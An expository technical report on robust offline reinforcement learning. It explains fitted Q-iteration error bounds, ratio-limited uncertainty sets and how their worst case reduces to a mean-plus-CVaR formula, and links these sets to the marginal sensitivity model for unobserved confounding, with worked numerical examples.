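# Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Quantile and CVaR Uncertainty Sets: Algorithms, Finite-Sample Bounds and Misspecification

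## What problem does robust offline reinforcement learning solve?

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. A system observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward, moves to a new state and repeats. Offline reinforcement learning has to use existing records, rather than new experiments, to find a good rule for choosing actions. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) gives clinical trials, recommendation systems and online education as typical uses. In all three, people are part of the environment, so an accurate simulator is hard to build and careless experiments are risky.

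Ordinary offline reinforcement learning assumes that the learned rule will operate in the same environment that produced the records. Robust offline reinforcement learning drops this assumption. The analyst sets a limit on how far the environment may have changed, and the method computes how well a rule performs under the worst change within that limit, or searches for the rule whose worst case is best. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Bennett, Kallus and colleagues, 2024) sets this limit by allowing each transition probability to grow or shrink by at most a set factor.

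### Markov decision processes and value functions

The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states $s$, a set of actions $a$, a reward $r(s,a)$, which we can take to lie between 0 and 1, and a transition kernel $P(s' \mid s,a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to next state $s'$. The next state depends only on the current state and action, and the earlier history adds nothing. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that picks an action in each state. A discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less, and the value of a policy is its expected discounted total:

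$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\right].$$

Since no reward exceeds 1, a policy's total discounted reward is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$. This number is also a rough horizon. With $\gamma = 0.9$ it equals 10, and rewards much more than ten steps ahead matter little.

The Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ gives the expected discounted total for someone who starts in state $s$, takes action $a$ and follows $\pi$ from then on. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which splits that total into the immediate reward and everything after it:

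$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P(\cdot \mid s,a)}\left[Q^\pi(s',\pi(s'))\right].$$

The right-hand side is defined for any function $f$ in place of $Q^\pi$. The Bellman operator $\mathcal{T}^\pi$ maps $f$ to $r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[f(s',\pi(s'))]$. If two functions differ by at most $d$ at every state-action pair, their images under $\mathcal{T}^\pi$ differ by at most $\gamma d$. This makes $\mathcal{T}^\pi$ a contraction, so it has exactly one fixed point, $Q^\pi$, and repeatedly applying it to any starting function gives a sequence that converges to $Q^\pi$.

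The Bellman equation for the best policy replaces $Q(s',\pi(s'))$ with $\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$. Its solution is $Q^\star$, and a policy that takes the action with the largest $Q^\star$ in each state is optimal.

### Fitted Q-evaluation and fitted Q-iteration

In the offline problem, the learner doesn't know $P$ but has a dataset of $n$ tuples $(s,a,r,s')$, each recording one observed transition. Theoretical analyses usually assume that the tuples are independent, with $(s,a)$ drawn from some data distribution $\mu$ and $s'$ drawn from $P$. In practice, tuples often come from the same trajectory and depend on one another.

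One way to evaluate a new policy is to weight each recorded trajectory by how much more likely the new policy makes it, but Jiang and Xie show why this fails over long horizons. If the data came from coin-flip choices between two actions and the new policy is deterministic, the weight of a trajectory that matches the new policy doubles at each step. After 20 steps the weight exceeds a million, and the estimate is too noisy to be useful. Learning a Q-function avoids this problem because many trajectories pass through the same states, and every visit to a state provides information about it.

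Fitted Q-evaluation uses least-squares regression to approximate repeated application of $\mathcal{T}^\pi$. The regression is over a function class $\mathcal{F}$, such as all linear functions of some features or all neural networks with a given architecture.

1. Choose a starting function $f_0$ in $\mathcal{F}$.
2. In round $k$, compute a regression target for every tuple from the previous function: $y = r + \gamma f_{k-1}(s',\pi(s'))$.
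3. Let $f_k$ be the function in $\mathcal{F}$ with the smallest average squared error $(f(s,a) - y)^2$ over the dataset.
4. After $K$ rounds, estimate $J(\pi)$ by averaging $f_K(s,\pi(s))$ over starting states.

Each target is noisy because it uses a single sampled next state, but its conditional mean given $(s,a)$ is exactly $(\mathcal{T}^\pi f_{k-1})(s,a)$. Least squares estimates this conditional mean, so each round approximately applies the Bellman operator.

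Fitted Q-iteration learns a policy by the same procedure, but with the target $r + \gamma \max_{a'} f_{k-1}(s',a')$. It outputs the greedy policy $\pi_K$, which takes the action with the largest $f_K$ in each state. Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the deep Q-network, which uses a neural network as the function class, approximates this scheme when it learns from recorded data and updates its targets slowly.

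### The standard error bound

Under conditions that the next paragraphs explain, the loss from using $\pi_K$ instead of an optimal policy $\pi^\star$ satisfies, up to a constant,

$$J(\pi^\star) - J(\pi_K) \;\lesssim\; \frac{\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon_n + \gamma^K}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $\varepsilon_n$ is the root-mean-square regression error of one round, measured on the data distribution. The concentrability $C$ is the largest ratio of how often a policy visits a state-action pair to how often the data contain it. For a finite class of $|\mathcal{F}|$ functions, the regression error is of order $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\log(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)/n}$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Chen and Jiang state the result as a sample size, showing that with enough rounds, on the order of $C\log(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)/(\epsilon^2(1-\gamma)^4)$ tuples reduce the loss to a fraction $\epsilon$ of the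 maximum possible value.

Fitted Q-evaluation shows most clearly where the terms come from. Jiang and Xie write the error of the final estimate, as an estimate of the first $K$ discounted rewards, as an exact sum:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{K-1} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}_{d_t}\left[f_{K-t} - \mathcal{T}^\pi f_{K-t-1}\right],$$

where $d_t$ is the distribution of the state-action pair that $\pi$ reaches at step $t$. Each bracket is the regression error of one round. The data control that error on average over $\mu$, while the sum needs it on average over $d_t$, and the change of distribution costs at most a factor $\sqrt{C}$. Adding up the discounts gives at most $1/(1-\gamma)$. The rewards after step $K$, which the sum ignores, are worth at most $\gamma^K/(1-\gamma)$. So evaluation pays one horizon factor. The analysis of fitted Q-iteration pays a second, because a policy that is greedy for a slightly wrong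 Q-function can lose a little at every step.

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the denominator multiplies every term by 100. A regression error of 0.01 and a concentrability of 4 then give a first term of 2, against a maximum possible return of 10. The iteration term falls below 1 after 44 rounds and becomes negligible soon after. Extra rounds reuse the same data, but halving the first term requires four times as many tuples.

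The bound depends on three properties of the function class and the data: realizability, completeness and concentrability.

Realizability means that the function class contains the Q-function the learner is looking for. In ordinary regression, the corresponding condition is enough for consistent learning, but fitted Q-evaluation can fail even when realizability holds. Jiang and Xie recall a 1996 result of Tsitsiklis and Van Roy showing that the iterates can diverge even with unlimited data, exact minimisation and a one-parameter linear class that contains the true Q-function.

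A two-state example in the same style shows how. There is one action, which leads from either state to state 2, and every reward is zero, so the true Q-function is zero. The class contains the functions that assign $\theta$ to state 1 and $2\theta$ to state 2, for any number $\theta$. Realizability holds because $\theta = 0$ gives the true Q-function. The data contain both states equally often, so coverage is good. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a starting value of $\theta = 1$, the current estimate for state 2 is 2, so both regression targets equal $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$. The least-squares fit is $\theta = (1 \times 1.8 + 2 \times 1.8)/5 = 1.08$. Each round multiplies $\theta$ by 1.08, so after 100 rounds it is about 2,200.

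The example lacks completeness, the condition that the Bellman operator maps every function in the class back into the class. The operator turns the pair $(\theta, 2\theta)$ into $(1.8\theta, 1.8\theta)$, which the class cannot represent, and the resulting error carries into the next round. Completeness makes every regression in the sequence well specified, so $\varepsilon_n$ goes to zero as the data grow. When completeness holds only approximately, Chen and Jiang measure the violation by the mean squared distance from $\mathcal{T}f$ to the nearest function in the class, for the worst $f$ in the class. This distance adds an error that more data will not remove.

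Completeness is hard to ensure because a larger function class can violate it more. In the two-state example, the class that contains only the zero function is complete. Adding the functions $(\theta, 2\theta)$ destroys completeness, and adding every function on the two states restores it. A practitioner whose regression fits badly therefore cannot be sure that a somewhat bigger network will help.

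Concentrability requires the data to cover the state-action pairs that the policy visits. If the policy visits a pair that the data never contain, $C$ is infinite and the bound is vacuous. The standard analysis of fitted Q-iteration requires the data to cover every policy the algorithm might return, since nobody knows in advance which one it will be. Chen and Jiang prove that some condition of this kind is unavoidable. Their example is a tree in which each sequence of actions leads to its own leaf and one leaf gives slightly more reward than the rest. With two actions and 20 steps, the tree has over a million leaves. Whatever the data distribution, any algorithm needs an exponentially large sample to find the best leaf, even though the function classes satisfy realizability and completeness.

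Whether completeness is equally unavoidable was an open question in 2019, and the answer depends on the form of the data. *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) tabulates the known cases. Foster and colleagues showed that a dataset of isolated transitions can still be insufficient when the class contains the Q-functions of all policies and the data cover all policies. Complete recorded trajectories can replace the completeness assumption in problems with a fixed number of steps and linear Q-functions. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (2025) extends this to policy evaluation. Completeness remains the usual assumption for regression on single transitions with a discounted infinite horizon, which is the setting of the robust methods.

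### Robust Markov decision processes

Everything so far concerns the kernel $P$ that generated the dataset, which the robust literature calls the nominal kernel. Even a perfect estimate of $Q^\pi$ under $P$ describes the wrong environment if the transition probabilities are different at deployment. Bennett and colleagues give three reasons why they might be: the environment may drift over time, other agents may react to the new policy, or an unobserved variable may have influenced both the recorded actions and their outcomes. For example, if doctors gave a drug mainly to patients who looked frail, and the records do not show frailty, the drug will look worse in the data than it is, and collecting more records of the same kind will not correct the error.

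A robust Markov decision process replaces the single kernel by an uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$, a collection of kernels centred on the nominal one. Bennett and colleagues admit a kernel $U$ if, for every state, action and next state,

$$\frac{1}{\Lambda} \;\le\; \frac{U(s' \mid s,a)}{P(s' \mid s,a)} \;\le\; \Lambda.$$

The analyst chooses the sensitivity parameter $\Lambda \ge 1$. The paper lets it vary with the state and action, but this report uses a single number for simplicity. When $\Lambda = 1$, the uncertainty set contains only $P$, and the problem is the ordinary, non-robust one.

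Suppose an action leads to a next state worth 10 with probability 0.9 and to one worth 0 with probability 0.1, and $\Lambda = 2$. The bad outcome may then have any probability from 0.05 to 0.2. In the worst case it is 0.2, which lowers the expected next-state value from 9 to 8.

The robust value of a policy is its lowest value over all kernels in the set. It helps to imagine an adversary who knows the policy and picks the kernel. The uncertainty set is rectangular if this adversary chooses separately for each state-action pair, so that a choice at one pair places no restriction on the choices elsewhere. The robust Q-function $Q^-$ then satisfies a robust Bellman equation:

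$$Q^-(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \inf_{U \in \mathcal{U}} \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim U(\cdot \mid s,a)}\left[Q^-(s',\pi(s'))\right].$$

According to *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data* (Panaganti, Xu and colleagues, 2022), Iyengar showed in 2005 that the robust operator is still a contraction. The paper states this result for the version that maximises over the next action. If two functions differ by at most $d$ everywhere, their expected next-state values differ by at most $d$ under every kernel, and so do their lowest expectations across kernels. Discounting shrinks the difference to at most $\gamma d$. The robust equation therefore has exactly one solution, and applying the robust operator repeatedly converges to it.

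The operator would contract without rectangularity, but its fixed point might not be the worst-case value of any single admissible environment. With a rectangular set, the adversary's worst choices at the separate state-action pairs form a single kernel in the set, the worst-case kernel. Rectangularity also adds some excess caution. Suppose a severe flu season makes one treatment riskier and another safer, while a mild season does the reverse. No season is bad for both treatments, but a rectangular set built from the same ranges includes a kernel that is, so the robust value may be lower than the value in any real season.

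The equation is hard to solve from data because its expectation is over the worst-case kernel, while every tuple comes from the nominal one. For the ratio limit above, the worst-case expectation has a closed form in terms of the nominal kernel's ordinary mean and a lower CVaR (the average of the worst outcomes). Fitted Q-evaluation and fitted Q-iteration can therefore still be used with a modified regression target.

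The robust problem also changes what counts as adequate data coverage. Ordinary evaluation is easy when the recorded decisions came from the policy under study, but Bennett and colleagues observe that the robust problem stays hard even then. The policy visits different states under the worst-case kernel than it did in the records, and the states that matter most may be those that appear least often in the data.

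Robustness in this sense differs from the pessimism common in ordinary offline reinforcement learning. Jiang and Xie describe pessimistic algorithms that choose the policy with the highest lower confidence bound, to avoid choosing one that looks good only because of a few lucky observations. This pessimism compensates for limited data and fades as the dataset grows. The uncertainty set stays the same width at any sample size, because we can't learn how much the new environment differs from the old one by collecting more data from the old one.

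### Three kinds of misspecification

The literature uses the word misspecification for several failures that have different causes and different remedies.

The robust formulation addresses kernel shift, in which the deployment kernel differs from the nominal one. If the deployment kernel lies inside the uncertainty set, the policy's actual value cannot be lower than its robust value, because the robust value is the minimum over all kernels in the set. This guarantee applies to the exact robust value, but an estimate of that value also has statistical and approximation error.

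The robust guarantee can fail if the uncertainty set is badly chosen. In the example with outcomes worth 10 and 0, suppose the bad outcome has probability 0.3 at deployment. That is three times its nominal probability, outside the limit of $\Lambda = 2$, and the expected next-state value is 7, below the robust lower bound of 8. A larger $\Lambda$ would have covered this case but lowered the guaranteed values everywhere. No finite $\Lambda$ covers a kind of breakdown that could never occur in the old environment, because a ratio limit gives probability zero to every next state that has probability zero under the nominal kernel. The set's shape can also be too conservative, as with the flu seasons. The robust value is then a valid lower bound but may be too low to be useful.

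Function-class misspecification means that the chosen functions cannot represent the true mean of the regression target. An uncertainty set does not protect against it. In the two-state example, each state has only one possible successor, so every admissible kernel equals the nominal one for any value of $\Lambda$. The robust operator is therefore the same as the ordinary operator, and $\theta$ still grows by 8 per cent a round. The estimate diverges even if the deployment environment is identical to the old one and the analyst sets $\Lambda = 10$ for safety.

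When the iterates stay bounded, the error is less visible. A larger $\Lambda$ changes the function that the regression has to represent, but not the function class. The fitted function can then lie above the true robust Q-function in some states, so a value that users take for a worst case is too optimistic. Panaganti and colleagues, who limit the total variation distance between kernels instead of their ratio, obtain a bound for robust fitted Q-iteration that includes this error explicitly. The bound has a term proportional to the square root of the completeness error, multiplied by $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. This term does not shrink as the number of tuples grows, and they describe such approximation errors as inevitable. Under the ratio limit, the size of the error depends on how well the class can represent the worst-case targets, which depends on the form of those targets.

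## How do limits on transition probabilities lead to a quantile and a CVaR?

Applying the robust Bellman operator means solving a small optimisation problem for each state-action pair, and rectangularity allows these problems to be solved separately. Given a current estimate $f$ of the Q-function, each possible next state $s'$ has a value $v(s')$, which is $f(s',\pi(s'))$ when evaluating a policy and $\max_{a'} f(s',a')$ when learning one. The adversary changes the nominal probabilities of these states, within the limits, to minimise the average value. The solution uses a quantile and a lower CVaR, both standard in financial risk management.

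### The quantile and the lower CVaR

Let $X$ be the next-state value $v(s')$ when $s'$ comes from the nominal kernel, and let $F(x)$ be the probability that $X$ is at most $x$. The threshold $\beta(s,a)$ is the lower $\tau$-quantile of $X$, which is the smallest $x$ for which $F(x) \ge \tau$.

Suppose $X$ takes the values 0, 2, 5, 8 and 10 with probability 0.2 each. Then $F(0) = 0.2$ and $F(2) = 0.4$, so the quantile at level 1/3 is 2.

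The lower CVaR at level $\tau$ is the average of the worst $\tau$-fraction of outcomes. In the example, the worst third consists of the full 0.2 of probability on the value 0 and 0.133 from the value 2, so its average is $(0.2 \times 0 + 0.133 \times 2)/0.333 = 0.8$. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2002) shows that the lower CVaR is also the average of the quantiles at levels between 0 and $\tau$.

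Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a formula that avoids sorting the outcomes. In the form that applies to low values rather than large losses, it is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau(X) = \max_b \left\{ b + \frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\left[(X-b)_-\right] \right\}, \qquad (x)_- = \min(x,0).$$

The expectation is the negative of the mean shortfall below $b$. Raising $b$ slightly raises the first term by the same amount and lowers the second by $F(b)/\tau$ times that amount. The expression therefore increases while $F(b)$ is below $\tau$ and decreases once it is above, so the $\tau$-quantile is a maximiser. In the example, $b = 2$ gives $2 + 3 \times 0.2 \times (-2) = 0.8$, while $b = 1$ gives 0.4 and $b = 3$ gives 0.6. Since the CVaR is the maximum over all thresholds, a wrong threshold can only make the result too low.

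Rockafellar and Uryasev assumed for simplicity that the distribution has no jumps. Acerbi and Tasche proved that the formula gives the average of the worst fraction for any distribution with a finite lower tail, including discrete ones.

### An upper limit alone

The simplest set that leads to a CVaR limits only how much a probability can grow. Deng, Khan and Zou (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, use the set of kernels whose ratio to the nominal kernel lies between 0 and $1/\tau$. Let $W$ be the ratio of the new probability of a next state to its nominal probability. The new probabilities must sum to one, which means that $W$ must average to one under the nominal kernel. The adversary's problem is then

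$$\min_W \; \mathbb{E}[W X] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[W] = 1, \quad 0 \le W \le \frac{1}{\tau}.$$

The adversary multiplies the probability of the worst $\tau$-fraction of outcomes by $1/\tau$, which leaves no probability for the others. The lowest expectation is therefore the average over that fraction, which is the lower CVaR.

If the largest ratio is 2, then $\tau = 1/2$ and the five outcomes get probabilities 0.4, 0.4, 0.2, 0 and 0. The expected value falls from 5 to 1.8. The values 8 and 10, which together made up 40 per cent of the data, never occur in this worst case. An analyst who expects bad outcomes to become up to twice as common may not want to guard against the good ones disappearing.

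### Adding a lower limit

The two-sided set of Bennett and colleagues rules this out. It requires $W$ to lie between $1/\Lambda$ and $\Lambda$, so every outcome keeps at least a fraction $1/\Lambda$ of its nominal probability.

In the worst case, the lowest outcomes have weight $\Lambda$, the highest have weight $1/\Lambda$, and at most one value in between can have an intermediate weight. To see why, suppose that the worse of two outcomes has a weight below $\Lambda$ and the better one has a weight above $1/\Lambda$. The adversary can then move a little probability from the better outcome to the worse one. The total stays at one and the expectation falls, so the original weights were not the worst case.

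Ignore the intermediate weight for now, and let $p$ be the fraction of nominal probability that receives weight $\Lambda$. The weights average to one only if

$$p\Lambda + (1-p)\frac{1}{\Lambda} = 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{1 - 1/\Lambda}{\Lambda - 1/\Lambda} = \frac{1}{1+\Lambda}.$$

This fraction is the level $\tau$. The analyst chooses only $\Lambda$, and the requirement that probabilities sum to one then determines what fraction of outcomes counts as bad. The bad outcomes are the worst third at $\Lambda = 2$ and the worst fifth at $\Lambda = 4$.

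We can now split the weights into two layers. Every outcome has at least $1/\Lambda$, which contributes $1/\Lambda$ times the ordinary mean. The worst $\tau$-fraction has an extra $\Lambda - 1/\Lambda$, which contributes $(\Lambda - 1/\Lambda)\,\tau$ times the lower CVaR. Since $(\Lambda - 1/\Lambda)/(1+\Lambda) = 1 - 1/\Lambda$, the lowest expectation is

$$\inf_{U \in \mathcal{U}} \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim U(\cdot \mid s,a)}[v(s')] = \frac{1}{\Lambda}\,\mathbb{E}[v(s') \mid s,a] + \left(1 - \frac{1}{\Lambda}\right)\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau[v(s') \mid s,a], \qquad \tau = \frac{1}{1+\Lambda}.$$

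Both terms on the right use the nominal kernel, so a learner can estimate them from the recorded transitions. The robust Bellman operator multiplies this expression by $\gamma$ and adds the reward.

Bennett and colleagues prove the formula without tracking individual weights. They write any admissible kernel as a mixture $U = \frac{1}{\Lambda}P + (1-\frac{1}{\Lambda})G$. The two limits on $U$ then become limits on $G$: its ratio to $P$ lies between 0 and

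$$\frac{\Lambda - 1/\Lambda}{1 - 1/\Lambda} = \Lambda + 1.$$

The allowed choices of $G$ form the pure CVaR set at level $\tau = 1/(\Lambda+1)$, so the lowest expectation under $G$ is the lower CVaR at that level. Under the worst kernel, the next state comes from the old environment with probability $1/\Lambda$ and otherwise from the worst $\tau$-fraction of that environment's outcomes. The proof doesn't assume a continuous distribution or need to treat intermediate weights separately.

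Bennett and colleagues credit the closed form for the robust operator to Bruns-Smith and Zhou's *Robust Fitted-Q-Evaluation and Iteration under Sequentially Exogenous Unobserved Confounders* (2023), which derives it from results on CVaR and on single decisions. According to *An average-case sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding* (2022), Dorn and Guo had already shown that for a single decision, the worst-case weight takes only its two extreme values, depending on which side of a quantile the outcome falls.

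The same argument works for other limits. If $W$ must lie between $\ell$ and $u$, with $\ell < 1 < u$, the fraction with the upper weight is $(1-\ell)/(u-\ell)$, and the worst case is $\ell$ times the mean plus $1-\ell$ times the lower CVaR at that level. Bruns-Smith and Zhou need this general version because their limits also depend on how often the recorded decisions chose the action. If that frequency is $q$, their limits are $\ell = q + (1-q)/\Lambda$ and $u = q + (1-q)\Lambda$. The factor $1-q$ cancels in the fraction, so the level is again $1/(1+\Lambda)$. (They write $\tau$ for $\Lambda/(1+\Lambda)$, so their $1-\tau$ is the level $\tau$ here.) The weight on the mean does change, rising from 0.5 to 0.75 when $q = 0.5$ and $\Lambda = 2$.

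Dorn and Yap (2023), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Linear Estimators*, show that the CVaR formula for the worst case also covers sets with no upper limit. As the upper limit $u$ grows, the level shrinks to zero and the lower CVaR approaches the lowest possible outcome. In the limit, the worst case is $\ell$ times the mean plus $1-\ell$ times that outcome.

The closed form can also describe risk aversion in an environment that never changes. Deng and colleagues study agents that replace the expected next-state value by its lower CVaR at every step, and they point out that the resulting Bellman equation is the same as the robust one for the pure CVaR set. For the two-sided set, the corresponding agent averages the mean and the lower CVaR with weights $1/\Lambda$ and $1-1/\Lambda$. (An appendix of Bennett and colleagues prints these weights as $\Lambda$ and $1-\Lambda$, which contradicts their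 own lemma.)

### The five values worked through

At $\Lambda = 2$, the level is 1/3, the threshold is 2 and the lower CVaR is 0.8. The worst-case expectation is $\frac{1}{2} \times 5 + \frac{1}{2} \times 0.8 = 2.9$.

At $\Lambda = 4$, the level is 0.2. The worst fifth of outcomes consists only of the value 0, so the threshold and the lower CVaR are both 0, and the worst-case expectation is $\frac{1}{4} \times 5 = 1.25$.

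The adversary reaches these numbers with the following probabilities.

| Next-state value | Nominal | Ratio at most 2, no lower limit | Two-sided, Λ = 2 | Two-sided, Λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Expected value | 5 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 1.25 |

Adding the lower limit while keeping the upper limit at 2 raises the worst case from 1.8 to 2.9. If the immediate reward is 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the ordinary Bellman operator gives $1 + 0.9 \times 5 = 5.5$. The robust operator gives 3.61 at $\Lambda = 2$ and about 2.13 at $\Lambda = 4$.

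At $\Lambda = 2$, the value 2 has an intermediate weight of 1.5, because its probability rises from 0.2 to 0.3. The adversary cannot double the probabilities of both 0 and 2, because that would use 0.8 of the total and the other three outcomes must keep at least 0.1 each. It doubles the probability of 0 to 0.4, which leaves 0.3 for the value 2.

The best case works the same way, with the upper CVaR in place of the lower one. At $\Lambda = 2$, the average of the best third is 9.2, and the highest possible expectation is 7.1. From the records alone, an analyst who accepts this limit can say only that the expected next-state value is between 2.9 and 7.1.

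### The worst-case kernel

The closed form gives the lowest expectation, but some estimates also need the kernel that produces it, for example to work out which states the policy would visit. Let $V^-(s')$ be the policy's robust value from $s'$, and let $\beta(s,a)$ be the lower $\tau$-quantile of $V^-(s')$. Bennett and colleagues show that if $F(\beta(s,a)) = \tau$, a worst-case kernel $U^-$ satisfies

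$$\frac{U^-(s' \mid s,a)}{P(s' \mid s,a)} = \frac{1}{\Lambda} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{\Lambda}\right)\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbf{1}\left[V^-(s') \le \beta(s,a)\right],$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Substituting $1/\tau = 1 + \Lambda$ shows that the ratio is $\Lambda$ at or below the threshold and $1/\Lambda$ above it.

The adversary makes a next state more or less likely depending on how its value compares with those of the other possible next states. For example, a next state with value 5 may fall in the worst fraction of outcomes after an action that usually leads to values around 8, and the adversary then makes it more likely. If the action usually leads to values around 2, the same state is one of the better outcomes, so the adversary makes it less likely. The worst-case kernel also depends on the policy, since a different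 policy can change which next states have low values.

### Probability mass at the threshold

The condition $F(\beta) = \tau$ holds when next-state values have a continuous distribution, but it can fail when they are discrete. It fails in the example at $\Lambda = 2$, where $F(2) = 0.4$ and $\tau = 1/3$. The indicator formula gives both 0 and 2 a ratio of 2, so the probabilities become 0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, which sum to 1.1. The expectation computed from them is 3.1, higher than the true worst case of 2.9. Dividing the probabilities by 1.1 makes them sum to 1, but it lowers those of the three good outcomes to 0.091, below their limit of 0.1. The expectation is then about 2.82, lower than any admissible kernel can produce.

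The error can be much larger. If an action has only one possible next state, as in the earlier two-state example, the worst-case value is the value of that state. But all the probability is at the threshold, so the indicator formula multiplies that value by $\Lambda$.

The indicator formula fails when the worst $\tau$-fraction includes only part of the mass at the threshold. It is exact at $\Lambda = 4$, where the threshold is 0 and has probability 0.2. Since $F(0) = 0.2 = \tau$, the worst $\tau$-fraction includes all of that mass.

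Bruns-Smith and Zhou use an indicator in their closed form too. In place of the lower CVaR it has $\frac{1}{\tau}\mathbb{E}[X\,\mathbf{1}[X \le \beta]]$. The two expressions are related by

$$\beta + \frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\left[(X-\beta)_-\right] = \frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\left[X\,\mathbf{1}[X \le \beta]\right] + \beta\left(1 - \frac{F(\beta)}{\tau}\right).$$

The last term is zero when $F(\beta) = \tau$. At $\Lambda = 2$ in the example, the indicator term is 1.2 and the correction is $-0.4$, which gives the correct 0.8. The left-hand side needs no correction because an outcome exactly at the threshold has no shortfall, so it makes no difference whether the formula counts it as bad.

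Bruns-Smith and Zhou assume continuous states, but the problem can still arise. If many states have the same value, such as all the states in which a patient has died, the distribution of next-state values has mass at a single point. The left-hand side is therefore the safer basis for a regression target, and Bennett and colleagues use it.

Letting the indicator take a fractional value at the threshold can correct the worst-case kernel itself. Acerbi and Tasche choose the fraction so that the modified indicator averages exactly to $\tau$. In the example, the worst third includes all 0.2 of the probability on the value 0. The remaining $1/3 - 0.2 = 0.133$ comes from the value 2 and is two thirds of the 0.2 available there. Setting the indicator to 2/3 at the value 2 gives a ratio of $0.5 + 0.5 \times 3 \times 2/3 = 1.5$, the intermediate weight found above.

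Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, call this splitting a probability atom. They warn that the CVaR is not always the average of the outcomes beyond the quantile. With six equally likely losses and a tail probability of 5/12, the tail contains two and a half scenarios, so the average gives the two largest losses weight 2/5 each and the third largest 1/5.

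Splitting also keeps the worst-case value from jumping as the analyst varies $\Lambda$. In the five-value example, the threshold drops from 2 to 0 when $\Lambda$ reaches 4, but Acerbi and Tasche prove that the CVaR changes continuously with its level. Using the plain average of the outcomes at or below the threshold instead would make the worst-case expectation drop from close to 2 just before $\Lambda = 4$ to 1.25 at $\Lambda = 4$.

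### The limits of no change and unlimited change

At $\Lambda = 1$, the CVaR has zero weight and the closed form reduces to the ordinary mean. The level is 1/2, so the threshold is the median, but the threshold does not affect the result.

As $\Lambda$ grows, the weight on the mean and the level both fall towards zero, and the worst-case expectation approaches the lowest value that can occur under the nominal kernel. In the example, the CVaR has already reached this minimum at $\Lambda = 4$, so for larger $\Lambda$ the worst-case expectation is $5/\Lambda$, which is 0.5 at $\Lambda = 10$ and 0.05 at $\Lambda = 100$.

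A large $\Lambda$ also makes the result depend on a small part of the data. At $\Lambda = 9$, the CVaR averages over the worst tenth of next states. If the dataset contains 30 transitions from a state-action pair, only three of them fall in that tenth, and they determine eight ninths of the worst-case expectation. A learner would have to estimate most of the robust value from those three transitions unless its function class shares information between similar pairs.

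## How large should the uncertainty set be, and what does it do over many steps?

An analyst has to choose the sensitivity parameter $\Lambda$, and a sensible choice depends on why the recorded transition probabilities might be wrong.

The environment may change after the records end. In that case, the records describe the old environment correctly, and $\Lambda$ is a guess about the future.

The other is unobserved confounding, in which a hidden variable influenced both the decisions and the outcomes, as frailty did in the earlier drug example. The nominal kernel is then wrong even for the old environment. Suppose that half the patients in some recorded state are frail. The drug helps 40 per cent of frail patients and 80 per cent of the others, so it would help 60 per cent if everyone took it. Doctors give it to 75 per cent of the frail patients and 25 per cent of the others. Three quarters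 of the patients who took the drug are then frail, so the recorded success rate is $0.75 \times 0.4 + 0.25 \times 0.8 = 0.5$.

### From the odds of an action to limits on transitions

Bruns-Smith and Zhou limit this bias with the marginal sensitivity model, which Tan developed for single decisions. Let $q$ be the probability of action $a$ in state $s$ according to the records, and let $p$ be its probability when the hidden variable has a particular value. The model assumes that the hidden variable changes the odds of the action by at most a factor $\Lambda$:

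$$\frac{1}{\Lambda} \;\le\; \frac{p/(1-p)}{q/(1-q)} \;\le\; \Lambda.$$

In the drug example, $q = 0.5$, so the overall odds are 1. The odds are 3 for frail patients and 1/3 for the others, so the smallest valid $\Lambda$ is 3.

If the analyst could see the hidden variable, weighting each treated patient by $q/p$ would remove the bias. The weight is 2/3 for a frail patient and 2 for the others, and the weighted success rate is $0.75 \times \frac{2}{3} \times 0.4 + 0.25 \times 2 \times 0.8 = 0.6$. The real weights are unknown, but the odds limit bounds them. Since $q/p = q + q(1-p)/p$, and $(1-p)/p$ is between $1/\Lambda$ and $\Lambda$ times $(1-q)/q$,

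$$q + \frac{1-q}{\Lambda} \;\le\; \frac{q}{p} \;\le\; q + \Lambda(1-q).$$

The ratio of the true transition probability to the recorded one is the average weight of the patients who reached that next state, so it obeys the same limits. The limits depend on $q$ because the records show what happened to the fraction $q$ of patients who took the action. Only the remaining $1-q$ could have responded differently, and the probability of each outcome for them may differ from the recorded probability by up to a factor of $\Lambda$.

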